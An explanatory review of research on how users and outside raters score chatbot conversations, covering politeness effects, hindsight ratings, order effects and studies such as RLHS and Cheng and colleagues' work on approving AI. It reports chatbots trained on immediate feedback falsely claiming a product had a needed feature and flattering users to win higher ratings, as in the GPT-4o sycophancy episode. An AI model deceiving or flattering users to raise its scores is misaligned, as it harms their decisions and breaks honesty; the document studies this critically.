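Studies of machines with a body or a voice have produced more positive results. In *Media Equation Revisited* (Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues, 2009), 63 people talked for ten minutes with Max, an animated character. They then evaluated Max either by answering his own questions, by filling in a paper questionnaire while facing him, or by filling in the questionnaire in another room. The second condition can show whether Max's presence is enough to affect the ratings or whether he has to ask for them himself. The paper reports that the interview setting changed how favourably people rated Max, and interprets the difference as politeness.

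In Schneider's own experiment, 100 people used an Amazon Echo smart speaker, which apologised for a failed task in one condition and blamed the user in another. Participants rated the assistant aloud to the device and then again on a separate PC, and they gave it better ratings on the device. But the ratings also differed in order and format, since the first was spoken and the second typed. People may be more reluctant to say something harsh aloud than to click on it, whoever is asking. Schneider also cites a 2010 study in which people rated a website's tutorial more highly when the website itself asked than when they answered on a different computer.

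Humanlike features in an interface do not reliably make people answer as if a person were asking. Tourangeau (2001) reports experiments that added such features to web surveys and found little sign of social responses. But those surveys asked people about themselves rather than the quality of the survey program, so the experiments test the general theory more than the effect on ratings.

These experiments make a large, universal politeness bonus unlikely. The two larger experiments that had either the machine or an identical copy ask for the rating, on desktop computers and on phones, found no significant difference. The experiments that did find a bonus used small groups or changed something else along with the asker. A small bonus, or one limited to machines that talk, remains possible.

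### Rating requests inside a chat window

These experiments used desktop computers, handheld devices, an animated character and a voice assistant from before ChatGPT, so applying their results to a chatbot built on a language model is an inference. There are reasons to expect either a larger or a smaller effect with such a chatbot.

Current chatbots say "I", apologise, remember what the user said earlier and sound concerned, which are cues the Stanford researchers deliberately left out. If such cues trigger politeness, the effect should be stronger than it was with a desktop tutor. But hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, so the novelty is wearing off. Users may also think of the company when they give a score, and a chatbot doesn't normally tell them it performed extremely well before asking for their opinion.

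The kind of request matters too. A thumbs-up button under an answer is on the same screen as the conversation, but the chatbot itself only asks for feedback when it writes something like "Was I helpful?" The Stanford comparison comes closest to comparing that question with a form on a separate page. It doesn't show that politeness inflates thumbs-up ratings, and even if people were proven to rate a chatbot higher when it asks them itself, that wouldn't necessarily apply to a button.

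Lecture slides from Stanford University (2008) conclude from the original experiment that a product should not ask questions about itself. This rule is a sensible precaution, but fewer people will open a separate form. Those who do may have stronger opinions than the rest, and they may remember the conversation less well.

These drawbacks also make a change in scores hard to interpret. Suppose a company moves its request for ratings from an e-mail into the chat, and the average rises from 4.0 to 4.3 out of 5. Users may be being polite to the chatbot, but they may also remember the help more clearly, or the e-mail may have drawn replies mainly from people with complaints.

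The company could find out by randomly assigning users to one of three groups at the end of a chat. The first group would get the question from the chatbot, the second would get the same question on a plain form in the same window, and the third would get that form on a new page without the conversation. If the first group gave higher scores than the second, the reason would be who asked. A difference between the second and third groups would come from the setting, including how well people remember the chat. The company would have to check that similar shares of each group answered. It should also include chats that went badly, because politeness would raise those scores while better recall would lower them.

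Such a test would need far more people than the Stanford experiment. It would need about 175 ratings for each request to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, which is near the upper end of the range consistent with Heyselaar's data. To have the same chance of detecting a gap of 0.1, it would need nearly 1,600 ratings for each request.

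## Do people who took part in a conversation score it differently from outside readers?

Scores from people who have just talked to a chatbot can differ in three ways from scores by people who only read the transcript. Participants might give higher or lower scores on average. They might rank competing chatbots differently. Or their scores might be more precise, so it takes fewer ratings to tell a good chatbot from a bad one. A study can find one of these differences without the others.

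### The same conversations rated twice

In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) took participants' ratings from an existing dataset, iEval, and collected outside ratings of the same conversations. iEval contains 1,920 conversations with four chatbots built before 2022 (Blender, MIME, MEED and Plain). Participants acted out emotional situations, half positive and half negative, and talked to each chatbot for six turns. They then rated the chatbot's politeness, empathy, likability, repetitiveness and good sense from 1 to 5, and the conversation overall from 1 to 3.

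In October 2023 the researchers paid crowdworkers to read the conversations and answer the same questions. Three workers rated each conversation. The researchers rejected a quarter of the submitted work because of completion times or contradictory answers.

Both groups' ratings differed between chatbots, but the differences were clearer in the participants' ratings. The F statistic, which compares the variation between chatbots with the variation left over, was 257.92 for participants and 85.12 for outsiders. By a standard conversion, the choice of chatbot explained about 32% of the relevant variation in participants' ratings and 13% in outsiders'. Since F grows roughly in proportion to the number of conversations, outsiders would have needed to rate about three times as many to distinguish the chatbots equally well.

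Participants also rated positive and negative situations differently (F = 43.17), and the size of that difference depended on the chatbot (F = 9.80). Outside readers' ratings showed neither effect (p = .350 and p = .232). Participants may have noticed something about how the chatbots handled bad news that the readers missed. But participants had also acted happy or upset during the conversation, and some of that mood may have carried over into their ratings.

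### Agreeing about chatbots but not about conversations

The correlation between participants' and outsiders' ratings of the same conversation was only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. When the researchers compared average ratings per system, the correlation was 0.97. Averaging can account for this difference.

Suppose every rating is the sum of two parts, the chatbot's general level and something particular to that conversation. Suppose also that participants and outsiders agree completely about the general level and not at all about the rest. If the general level accounts for 32% of the variance in both groups' ratings, their ratings of the same conversation will have a correlation of 0.32. Now average the ratings over 240 conversations. The part particular to each conversation mostly cancels out, and its variance falls from 0.68 to 0.68/240, or about 0.003.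 The correlation between the averages is then

0.32 / (0.32 + 0.003) = 0.99

So the correlation between chatbots' average ratings can be near 1 even if outsiders can't tell which of a chatbot's conversations went well. In the real data they probably could tell to some extent, because the correlation across individual conversations was 0.32 even though differences between chatbots explained less of the outsiders' ratings than this example assumes.

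The correlation of 0.97 is also weaker evidence about ranking than it seems. The published p-values imply that it was calculated from only eight averages, presumably two per chatbot, one for positive situations and one for negative. When Svikhnushina and Pu compared only the order of the averages, the correlation fell to 0.61, which could be due to chance with so few averages (p = .11).

A single very good or very bad chatbot can cause such a discrepancy. Suppose participants give four chatbots average ratings of 1.5, 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6, while outsiders give them 1.6, 2.6, 2.5 and 2.4. The ordinary correlation is 0.94 because both groups rate the first chatbot far below the others. But they rank the other three in opposite orders, so the rank correlation is only 0.2. Something similar probably happened in the iEval comparison, where the outsiders' ratings clearly separated only one chatbot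 from the rest. Those ratings identified that chatbot, but the study doesn't show that they would have ordered the others correctly.

### How much of the gap comes from disagreement among outsiders

The outsiders also disagreed with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating, barely above chance. Svikhnushina and Pu also found alphas around 0 for outside ratings in DSTC9, another collection of chatbot conversations.

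Ratings this noisy can't correlate strongly with anything. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one outsider's rating, the reliability of an average of three is

3 × 0.11 / (1 + 2 × 0.11) = 0.27

The highest correlation such an average can have with another measure is the square root of its reliability, which is 0.52 here. The correlation per conversation would have been only about that high even if participants' ratings had contained no noise and outsiders had been looking for exactly the same things. Dividing the observed 0.32 by 0.52 gives 0.62, an estimate of the correlation with a very large panel of outsiders.

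Disagreement among outsiders therefore explains much of the gap, but not all of it. The rest could come from noise in the participants' own ratings or from a real difference in perspective. Only one participant rated each conversation, so the data can't separate these two causes.

Lack of effort may have contributed to the noise. The outside readers spent an average of 7.6 minutes on each assignment, which, judging by the study's totals, contained eight conversations. They therefore spent just under a minute reading each conversation and answering the questions about it.

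A test with an AI rater also suggests that the transcripts contained information the outside readers missed. The researchers gave GPT-4 the conversations with detailed instructions, and its ratings correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.59. GPT-4 had not taken part in the conversations either, so a rater can predict much of a participant's rating from the text alone. However, the researchers had designed the instructions to approximate participants' ratings, so the comparison between GPT-4 and the human readers was not equal.

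### Students who chatted and students who read

In the iEval comparison, participants and outside raters were recruited separately, more than a year apart. Finch, Finch and Choi (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, made the groups more alike by recruiting both from one university. There, 46 students held and rated 400 conversations, each 30 turns long, with four chatbots from 2020 and 2021. Another eight students read and rated the conversations. The study also included 32 crowdworkers and three chatbot developers as outside raters. All four groups used the same instructions and rating website.

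Agreement was low between all the groups. For scores on a five-point scale, averaged over the study's eight questions, alpha was 0.18 between participants and outside students, 0.20 between participants and crowdworkers, and 0.19 between outside students and crowdworkers, neither of whom had taken part. Participants therefore disagreed with outside readers about as much as the two groups of readers disagreed with each other, so low agreement between a participant and a reader is not in itself evidence that taking part changed the participant's judgement.

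The researchers also measured how far apart each group placed the chatbots. They calculated an effect size for every pair of chatbots and averaged the results, so a larger number means a sharper distinction. The table shows some of these averages, which can be compared across a row but not between scores and choices.

| Question | Participants | Outside students | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
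| Overall quality (score) | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Grammar and meaning (score) | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Avoids contradictions (score) | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Overall quality (choice of two) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Engaging (choice of two) | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

Participants' overall quality scores distinguished the chatbots no more clearly than outsiders' scores did, unlike in the iEval comparison. Participants did better than outsiders when choosing the better of two conversations, possibly because they had just held both, while outsiders had to read and compare two long transcripts.

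Outside readers were clearly better than participants at distinguishing chatbots by whether they contradicted themselves. Finch and colleagues suggest that readers are less influenced by their feelings about the conversation. Readers can also scroll back and check for contradictions, while participants are busy thinking of what to write next.

All the groups except the developers gave scores that led to similar comparisons between chatbots. For the same pair of chatbots, the effect sizes from any two of these groups rarely differed by more than 0.2 on average. The developers saw larger differences between chatbots than anyone else on almost every question, so experience with chatbots may matter more than having taken part in the conversation. But there were only three developers, and they may simply have been harsh or unusually attentive.

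Ram and colleagues (2018) had earlier compared ratings for more systems, 15 chatbots in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition. Finch and colleagues report that the correlation between users' average ratings and those of Amazon employees was 0.93. Together with the iEval result, this suggests that outside ratings usually show large differences between systems. They are less trustworthy for ranking systems with similar ratings.

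Participants' ratings were more precise than outsiders' in the iEval comparison and in choices between two conversations, but less precise on contradictions. Developers should therefore run a small trial with the question they intend to ask to find out how many ratings to collect.

### Do participants give higher scores?

In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), 39 crowdworkers held and rated 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, half about an emotional experience and half about a topic from Wikipedia. For 96 of the conversations, three outsiders also gave ratings and were told to answer as if they were the user.

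Users gave the Wikipedia conversations an average of 3.96 out of 5 for how much they liked them, while outsiders gave 3.56. For the emotional conversations, the averages were almost the same, at 3.47 and 3.50. The two Wikipedia averages cover different sets of conversations, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that users were more generous. The researchers chose the outsiders' sample to include about equal numbers of conversations at each level of the users' scores for similarity of style. Users had given most of the Wikipedia conversations high style scores, and they tended to like conversations with high style scores, so the sample contained a larger share of conversations that users disliked. A rough calculation from the published correlation puts the users' average for the Wikipedia sample at about 3.5, close to the outsiders' 3.56.

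In the speech translation study by Attanasio and colleagues, the adjusted gap between the speakers' 1,358 ratings and the 380 ratings from their replacements was 0.009 points (p = .873). This is good evidence that taking part in an exchange doesn't by itself raise its scores by much.

But the task was very different from a chat. Each speaker read aloud a prepared request of 40 to 60 words, had no reply to respond to, and returned an average of six days later to rate a translation he could not read. The replacements had the same information as the speakers about how well the Portuguese reader had understood the translation. A speaker therefore knew little that a replacement didn't, and had no conversation to enjoy or regret. Someone who has spent half an hour discussing a personal problem with a chatbot knows more that an outside reader doesn't, and may have enjoyed or regretted the conversation.

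Other research has found differences in such richer settings. Komatani, Takeda and Okada (2023) compared annotations by participants and outsiders in a collection of recorded dialogues. Svikhnushina and Pu describe the differences between the two groups' perceptions as significant, but participants may not have given higher scores on average. None of these studies establishes that taking part generally raises scores. There is better evidence that a participant's score depends on whether they wanted to talk to the chatbot to begin with.

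### Getting the partner one chose

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. Regardless of that choice, the researchers then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text conversation with an AI or a human, and told them which it was. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the analysis covered 944 people across both.

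On average, people who got the kind of partner they had chosen, AI or human, reported more empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction, and a stronger wish to continue. Getting their choice raised their ratings of AI partners but had no significant effect on their ratings of human partners.

Among people who had chosen an AI partner, those who got one were more satisfied than those who got a human, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. Among people who had chosen a human, those who got an AI were only slightly more satisfied than those who got a human, and did not report significantly more empathy or enjoyment. Subtracting the published differences suggests that people who had wanted an AI rated their satisfaction with AI partners about half a standard deviation higher than people who had wanted a human did.

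The AI may have behaved differently with people who were pleased to talk to it. To check this, the researchers had a language model code how much empathy the AI expressed in each conversation. They found no difference in the empathy shown to people who had chosen an AI and people who had not (p = .98). This suggests that people judged similar replies differently, although the coding covered only empathy and the conversations may have differed in other ways.

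The researchers assigned partners at random, but participants chose which kind of partner they wanted. People who choose an AI may already like AI systems, and may rate them highly whether or not anyone asks what they want. They were not generous raters in general, since they gave human partners no higher scores than other people did. But the experiment can't separate the satisfaction of getting one's choice from an existing liking for AI. To separate them, researchers could measure everyone's attitude to AI first, then let only a random half of the participants choose.

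Under either explanation, ratings collected from a real product's users probably overstate how much other people would like the same conversations, because those users have mostly chosen to use it. If an employer then gives a chatbot to all its staff, including those who would rather ask a colleague, its scores will probably fall. Outside readers don't have this bias, although their opinions of AI can still affect their ratings if they know who wrote the replies.

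### Which rater suits which target?

Whether participants or outsiders make better raters depends on what is being measured. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) sets out a framework that distinguishes a user's experience from an outsider's assessment, the quality of a result from how much people like it, and the final output from the process of producing it. The researchers applied it to five tasks, using four language models that have since been replaced.

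In one task, people solved crosswords with help from a model and rated how helpful and enjoyable it was to use. The researchers also measured the accuracy of the solutions. A player can find a model helpful because it answers quickly and confidently, even if its suggestions are wrong. Accuracy is therefore better evidence of actual help than the player's rating, which measures perceived help. Across the five tasks, Lee and colleagues found that the model that did best when tested without a user was not always the best one to work with.

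Outsiders can only guess the answers to questions about a participant's own impression. Numaya and colleagues asked users and outsiders how similar the chatbot's style was to the user's. The users' answers correlated strongly with how much they liked the conversation (0.75 for emotional conversations and 0.67 for Wikipedia topics). The outsiders' answers had no clear positive correlation with the users' answers about style (−0.28 and 0.01).

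In one conversation about taxes, the chatbot wrote casually from the start and the user gradually did the same. Outside readers rated the similarity of their styles 4.33 on average, but the user rated it 2. The researchers suggest that he had noticed having to adapt, while the outside readers noticed that the styles ended up alike. A user who enjoyed a conversation may give high scores to everything about it, including its style, so these ratings don't prove that a matching style makes people like a chatbot.

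Expert readers can come closer to the participants' view. In *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 31 people each discussed a personal goal with five AI coaches, and three professional coaches rated the 155 transcripts on the same questions. Agreement between the users and the experts' average, measured by an intraclass correlation with a maximum of 1, was 0.52 for how usable the coach was and 0.48 for how well it helped to set goals. It was only 0.25 for questions about motivation, such as whether the user felt encouraged to change.

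An AI rater, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with users less than the experts did on every group of questions except motivation, where its agreement was 0.26. GPT-4's success in the iEval comparison therefore doesn't show that language models can generally stand in for participants.

Experts and users may also value different things. Professional coaches told Srinivas and colleagues that a good coach explores the client's reasons for wanting to change. Yet users were less satisfied with AI coaches that helped them do this, after controlling for their other answers. One of the AI coaches asked about motivation but also asked far too many questions, which may explain the result. Even if users do dislike questions about motivation, the experts could still be right that these questions help people reach their goals. Neither satisfaction scores nor experts' opinions of transcripts can show whether they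 do.

Garg, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict in *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers*, a study of a chatbot for young people who look after a sick relative or friend. They trained a version of the Gemma 3 model on invented conversations between caregivers and a supportive companion. Three well-being experts preferred the trained version to the alternatives, partly because its replies were warm. An AI judge preferred its replies to the original model's in 85% of the pairs for which it reached a decision. The researchers then had 90 young caregivers each use one of the two models. Those who used the trained version tended to describe it as practical and brief, with more advice than emotional support, while those who used the original found it more emotional and less practical.

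Taking part in the conversation is only one possible reason for this conflict. The experts and the AI judge rated replies to test messages, while the caregivers rated their own conversations. No caregiver used both models, so none could compare them. Still, the developers wanted the chatbot to make caregivers feel supported, so the caregivers' reports matter more here than an expert's view that a reply sounds warm.

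Developers who want to know whether people enjoyed a conversation, felt understood or would come back should therefore ask the participants, and assign them to systems at random so that each system gets a similar mix of enthusiasts and sceptics. Outside readers with time to check the transcript are better at finding contradictions. To find factual errors, raters also need to look up the answers, because participants often ask about things they don't know. Participants can judge better than outside readers whether advice worked, but only after they have tried it.

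## Do scores given at the end of a session hold up later?

When users rate advice at the end of a chat, they usually haven't acted on it yet. Their score is partly a forecast of how useful the advice will be, and they base that forecast on what the chatbot has just told them. A chatbot can therefore get a higher score by giving better advice or by making users more optimistic about bad advice.

### How a rating can rise while the advice gets worse

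*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated online shop. A customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture. Set A costs $1,860 and set C costs $1,438, and both have 8K. Set B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't specify a resolution. Only the chatbot can see these details. A chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of the chat told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer chose B. Another chatbot, trained on ratings that took the outcome into account, recommended C.

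Suppose B turns out to have only 4K resolution, and the customer values an 8K set at $2,000 and a 4K set at $900.

| | Chatbot recommends C | Chatbot recommends B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,438 | $1,010 |
| Gain the customer expects | $562 | $990 |
| Gain the customer gets | $562 | −$110 |

The false claim raises the expected gain by $428 and lowers the actual gain by $672. A customer who compared the two chatbots before the delivery would probably prefer the one that had misled them.

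Immediate ratings are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A user who rates a chatbot right away is judging the outcome they expect, and the chatbot can influence that expectation directly. Hindsight ratings depend on the actual outcome, so the main way to raise them is to help the user make a better decision.

Some outcomes, such as the results of a career change, may take years to judge, while others, such as a television's resolution, can be checked on the first day. Suppose advice brings a benefit of between 0 and 1 each week, and each week counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The total benefit is at most 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. After n weeks, the remaining benefit can be worth up to 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.9 after five weeks and 1.2 after twenty. Liang and colleagues use this kind of bound to show that choices made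 later are closer to those of someone who could see the whole future.

### What happened when shoppers learned the outcome

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on 200 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. For each of ten shopping scenarios, the researchers randomly assigned ten people to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten to one trained with hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Meta's language model Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

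Each participant had one requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about that feature and the price. The chatbot gave prewritten replies. Participants then decided whether to buy something and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Next, buyers found out whether the product met the requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

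The researchers also scored each decision's "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In the television example, C would score 1 and A would score 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
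|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret, based on returns | 64% | 23% |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two chatbots' first ratings differed by 0.05 points (95% interval about −0.2 to +0.3), too little to tell which gave better advice. Their second ratings differed by 1.06 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations. Among users of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating had no significant correlation with true utility (p = 0.47).

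But immediate scores aren't always wrong. For the chatbot trained with hindsight, the first rating correlated with true utility, and average satisfaction hardly changed once people knew the outcome. In Attanasio and colleagues' speech translation study, learning the outcome also lowered ratings by less than half a point. Scores seem to fall further when the system was more misleading.

The experiment is stronger evidence about finding out that a chatbot was wrong than about living with its advice. Participants typically finished in about five minutes, didn't spend their own money and learned the outcome from a message on the screen. Some may have lowered their second rating because being asked the same question again after bad news made them think they should. The very small p-values for the differences between the chatbots were also calculated as if the participants were independent, although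 they saw only ten scenarios, so the p-values are a poor guide to how much the results would vary with other products.

### Training on simulated outcomes

A developer can't easily wait for thousands of customers to receive their televisions. Liang and colleagues instead used a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, to play the customer and to predict what would happen. They called their method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and it produced training data in four steps:

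1. The simulated customer consulted the chatbots of two shops about a product with a required feature.
2. The customer decided what to buy, if anything.
3. The larger model supplied the outcome, such as whether the television had 8K.
4. The customer chose the shop with the more satisfactory service, and the researchers used that choice to train the chatbot.

For comparison, they trained other chatbots on choices made without the third step. They collected 10,000 training choices each for shopping, restaurant recommendations, and advice on online courses.

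In one simulated test, a shopping chatbot trained on immediate feedback averaged a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. With hindsight training, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. Training also affected results on a test unrelated to shopping, which measured whether a model can recognise invented facts in answers to questions. Accuracy was 0.57 before training, 0.50 after training on immediate feedback and 0.58 after hindsight training.

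This can work even when the simulated outcomes are imperfect. The chatbot's claims don't affect the simulator's errors, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. Utility was positive, at 0.12, even when the chatbot's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes. But a simulator that consistently overrated one brand would train the chatbot to recommend that brand.

The method also depends on a model judging services as people would. The researchers tested this on ten scenarios, with 30 people for each, and the model's choice matched the majority's in all ten. With so few scenarios, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 70%.

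A more serious limit is that customers usually learn only about the product they bought. In one scenario, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it and found that it had adjustable racks, so they had no reason to suspect they had paid $180 too much. The researchers also tried a version of the training that revealed information about every option, but real customers rarely get that information.

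Shopping is easy to simulate because a product either has the required feature or lacks it. To simulate the outcome of advice about a divorce, a model would have to predict how several people would behave over months or years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need more elaborate simulations.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

Immediate ratings misled OpenAI twice, first in training and then in testing, with the flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, which OpenAI published on 29 April, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the signals the company already used to shape its models. In a second account, on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had combined an extra reward signal from these ratings with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

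OpenAI said the thumbs signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It gave no figures for how much each change contributed to the flattery, so the role of thumbs data is plausible but unproven.

Three kinds of test failed to stop the launch:

- Automated tests: the model generally did well on fixed sets of questions, but none of the tests used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too much.
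- User trials: OpenAI looked at users' thumbs, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the model. These are also short-term reactions, so a model trained to win thumbs could do well in the trial for the same reason that it was flattering.
- Expert testing: sycophancy wasn't explicitly part of the testers' checks, and some of them were more concerned about tone and style.

OpenAI launched the model because users had reacted favourably to it, despite testers' unease. Two days later, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that there was a problem, and it changed the model's system prompt that night.

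OpenAI promised to heed expert judgement, add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and let volunteers try some models earlier. It also said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but didn't explain how it would measure this.

### Flattering advice gets better ratings

The GPT-4o case involved several changes at once, so it can't show how much flattery affects ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Participants then answered questions on seven-point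 scales.

| Question | Effect of the approving version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |

The last measure combined willingness to apologise, to improve the situation and to change one's own behaviour. People who talked to the approving version were less willing to do these things but rated its responses more highly. A developer who chose between the two versions by their ratings would therefore release the approving one.

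In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. The effects on their beliefs and intentions were larger. Approval raised their sense of being in the right by 2.07 points in one experiment and 1.55 in the other, and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.34 and 1.04 points. In messages to the other person, about 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

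One of these experiments labelled the same replies as coming from either a human or an AI. The human label raised quality ratings by 0.64 points but made no significant difference to how much the replies changed people's judgement of the conflict. People can therefore rate advice lower because they think it came from an AI and still be influenced by it.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral adviser. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the disapproving version in the live chats had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference in ratings may come from people disliking being told off. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to design.

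It's also unclear how many participants in the live chats should have apologised, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous disputes. The study measured intentions straight after the chat, so it doesn't show who later apologised or whether anyone came to regret the advice. It does show that an AI's approval can raise its rating while making people less willing to repair a relationship.

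### Thumbs-up in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns among users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They defined a conversation's "disempowerment potential" as its potential to lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. For example, a chatbot might agree with a user that their colleagues are spying on them, or write a break-up message for the user to send unchanged.

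A language model rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for each kind of risk. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rate of moderate or higher risk of any kind was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% for software development. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. This standard is loose, because a rater who always answered "mild" would fail it only when the correct answer was "severe".

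The researchers then examined a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up at a higher rate than average. Other differences between the conversations could explain this, since people who ask about relationships may give thumbs-up more readily than people whose code doesn't work. Only a minority of users leave feedback, too. But the result agrees with the finding of Cheng and colleagues, whose experiments avoid the problem of comparing different conversations by assigning replies at random.

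The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that approval fell below average in conversations with signs that users had acted on what the chatbot gave them. Some had sent messages that the chatbot wrote for them and regretted it at once. Approval did not fall in the same way among users who had adopted false beliefs. In the December sample, Sharma and colleagues found that most of these users still held the belief and expressed no regret, even though some had ended relationships or lost money. Users won't correct their ratings later if they never recognise that the advice was wrong.

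The researchers could also detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. If someone sent a message on the AI's advice, it backfired badly, and they never reopened the chat, the original thumbs-up would stay. A company that trains on these ratings would then keep rewarding the advice that caused the harm.

### Later ratings have their own faults

A developer could ask people to rate the same advice again after a few weeks. Liang and colleagues' participants gave both ratings in one short sitting, and Cheng and colleagues asked their questions right after the advice, so neither study can show how the scores would have changed over time. A later rating would also measure things other than the quality of the advice.

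People forget what a chatbot told them. After a month, a user may remember that a holiday went badly but not that the chatbot had warned about the weather. Showing users the conversation again would help. People also remember whether they returned a product more easily than how satisfied they were with the chat, so researchers should ask about specific events as well as for an overall score.

People also tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result was mostly luck. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Suppose sound advice works for 70% of users and poor advice for 50%, and users give 5 points if it worked and 2 if it didn't. Sound advice then averages 4.1 points and poor advice 3.5. If only one user rates each kind of advice, the poor advice gets the higher score 15% of the time, and the scores are equal 50% of the time. With 100 users rating each, the poor advice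 has the higher average less than 1% of the time.

Averaging ratings across many users doesn't remove the effect of luck when the same event affects them all. If a chatbot tells thousands of people to invest their savings just before the stock market crashes, nearly all of them will rate the advice badly afterwards, however sensible it was when they got it. An expert who sees only what was known at the time could judge the advice separately, but may not know what mattered to the user.

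Some users won't answer a second survey. Suppose 1,000 people give a chatbot an average score of 4.2, and the 300 who reply a month later give it an average of 3.6. If those 300 originally gave it an average of 3.7, their opinion has hardly changed, and most of the apparent fall comes from more satisfied users not replying. Researchers should therefore compare the two scores from the same people and check how those who didn't reply differed at the start.

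The first rating can also affect the second, because people may want to appear consistent. To measure this, a developer could randomly assign people to give a rating either only after a month or both immediately and after a month. If similar people reply in both groups, a difference between the groups' one-month scores would show the effect of the first rating. The developer should separately analyse people who never followed the advice, since they can't know whether it would have worked.

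## Do earlier items in a rating session change later scores?

Raters usually score many answers in one sitting, and they may judge each one partly by what came before it. Suppose a rater using a 0 to 10 scale would give five answers scores of 5, 9, 5, 1 and 5 if they saw each one on its own. The table shows invented scores for the same answers under different influences.

| Influence | Scores |
|---|---|
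| None | 5, 9, 5, 1, 5 |
| Assimilation | 5, 8, 6, 2, 4 |
| Contrast | 5, 10, 4, 0, 6 |
| Anchoring | 6, 9, 6, 3, 6 |
| Drift | 5, 9, 4, 0, 3 |
| Fatigue | 5, 9, 5, 5, 5 |

Assimilation pulls a score towards the previous one, so the third answer gets a 6 after an 8. Contrast pushes a score away from the previous one, so the same answer gets a 4 after a 10. Anchoring pulls a score towards a reference point, in this example a sample answer marked 10 that stays on the screen. When the reference point is the previous score, the result is assimilation. Drift is a gradual change in the rater's standard, here towards strictness. Fatigue makes a rater less careful. The rater in the last row stopped reading after the third answer and gave the rest a 5.

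### A sample reply marked 100

Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested anchoring on 77 crowdworkers. Each worker rated chatbot replies to 50 short Reddit conversations for readability and coherence (whether the reply fitted the conversation), using any number they liked. The replies came from three models of a kind that is now obsolete.

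The researchers randomly chose 41 of the workers to also see an anchor, which was the reply from the original conversation with a score of 100 for both qualities. The anchor appeared on the rating screen, so the experiment tested the effect of a reference point, not of an earlier item. Some workers answered both questions on one screen, and others answered them on separate screens. The table gives average scores and agreement between workers, measured as an intraclass correlation.

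| Measure | No anchor | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, one screen | 58.9 | 72.9 |
| Average score, separate screens | 61.3 | 69.0 |
| Readability agreement, one screen | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Coherence agreement, one screen | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Readability agreement, separate screens | 0.87 | 0.84 |
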